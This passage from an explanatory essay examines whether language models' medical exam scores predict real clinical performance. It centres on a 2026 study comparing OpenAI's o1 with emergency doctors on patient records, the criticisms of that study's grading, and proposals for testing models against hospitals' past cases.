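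Tests outside medicine also often lack strong evidence of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about tests of language models. According to García-Hidalgo and colleagues, only about 53% of the tests had any evidence that they measured what their designers claimed.

One could argue that patients need correct decisions, however a model reaches them. If a model consistently outperforms doctors on real cases, it matters little that different exam questions are hard for the model than for doctors. This argument depends on evidence from real cases, some of which now favours the models.

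### A model ahead of doctors in the emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors on the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026. The model and the doctors each suggested diagnoses at three points, using the information in the record at that time. At triage, this was little more than the patient's complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note. Two other doctors graded the suggestions without knowing who had made them. The scores are the percentages of patients for whom the suggestions included the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

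| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is much better evidence of clinical ability than an exam score. The records were private, so o1 is very unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers chose the patients at random, did not tidy up the notes, and gave o1 no answer options. Adam Rodman, a co-author, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

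At triage, o1 scored 29 points below its 96% on MedQA, so the exam was a poor guide to how often it would be right. But the doctors found these patients difficult too, and o1 did at least as well as they did, as one might have predicted from its exam score.

At triage, o1 led one doctor by 9 patients and the other by 13. By admission, its leads were 2 and 9, and the lead of 2 could be due to chance. The two doctors differed from each other by 4 to 7 patients at each stage, and a different pair might have done better or worse. allenlimd, whose criticism *Science* also published as an online letter, points out that doctors do not act on a list of diagnoses at triage alone, because they go on to examine the patient and order tests.

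That criticism limits the practical value of o1's lead, but the lead is still real. It is also surprising, because models did badly in other tests with incomplete information. One difference is that o1 only had to interpret notes by nurses and doctors who had already questioned the patients and decided what mattered. The two doctors had the same notes and could not see the patients either, so the study compares how well o1 and doctors interpret records, not how well they look after people in an emergency department.

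Longer lists of suggestions could also have helped o1. allenlimd notes that grading on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave credit for the right diagnosis anywhere on the list, and that the model put it first in 66.3% of cases and in its top ten in 81.2%. In the emergency cases, however, the graders usually could not tell whether a list came from o1 or a doctor, and they would probably have noticed if o1's lists had been much longer.

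The criticism is more damaging to the study's best-known result, o1's 89% on management reasoning against 34% for doctors. The doctors' answers came from the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, so different people graded the two sets at different times. The rubric also gave long answers many chances to earn points. One question about unexplained weight loss offered 19 points across 22 items, and an abdominal scan earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient could afford food.

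o1's advantage was smaller or uncertain where long lists helped less. It was not significantly better than doctors at naming the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and doctors 74%, but the difference could be due to chance.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept, because the important decisions in emergency care are often how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them. They gave o1 only text, while doctors can also hear how distressed a patient is and look at a scan.

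### Evidence from live care

None of these studies measured whether patients recovered better because a model was used in their care. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials to measure this. In July 2026, Ghassemi told Spichak that there was not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 761 evaluations of language models, only 5% of which used data from real patient care, and another review that found just four published studies of models in clinical workflows.

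The urgent care study of Google's AMIE came closer than the emergency study to testing a whole encounter, because AMIE had to interview the patients itself. But the researchers tested only one system, so they could not show whether a model with a higher exam score would have done better.

To measure how well exam scores predict performance in live care, researchers would need several models with different scores, working with similar patients. As an easier first step, Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals test the same models on public question sets and on their own past cases, then report how well the exam scores predicted the results on those cases. Hospitals would not have to share patient records, and researchers could see which question sets were worth using before anyone tested a model on patients.
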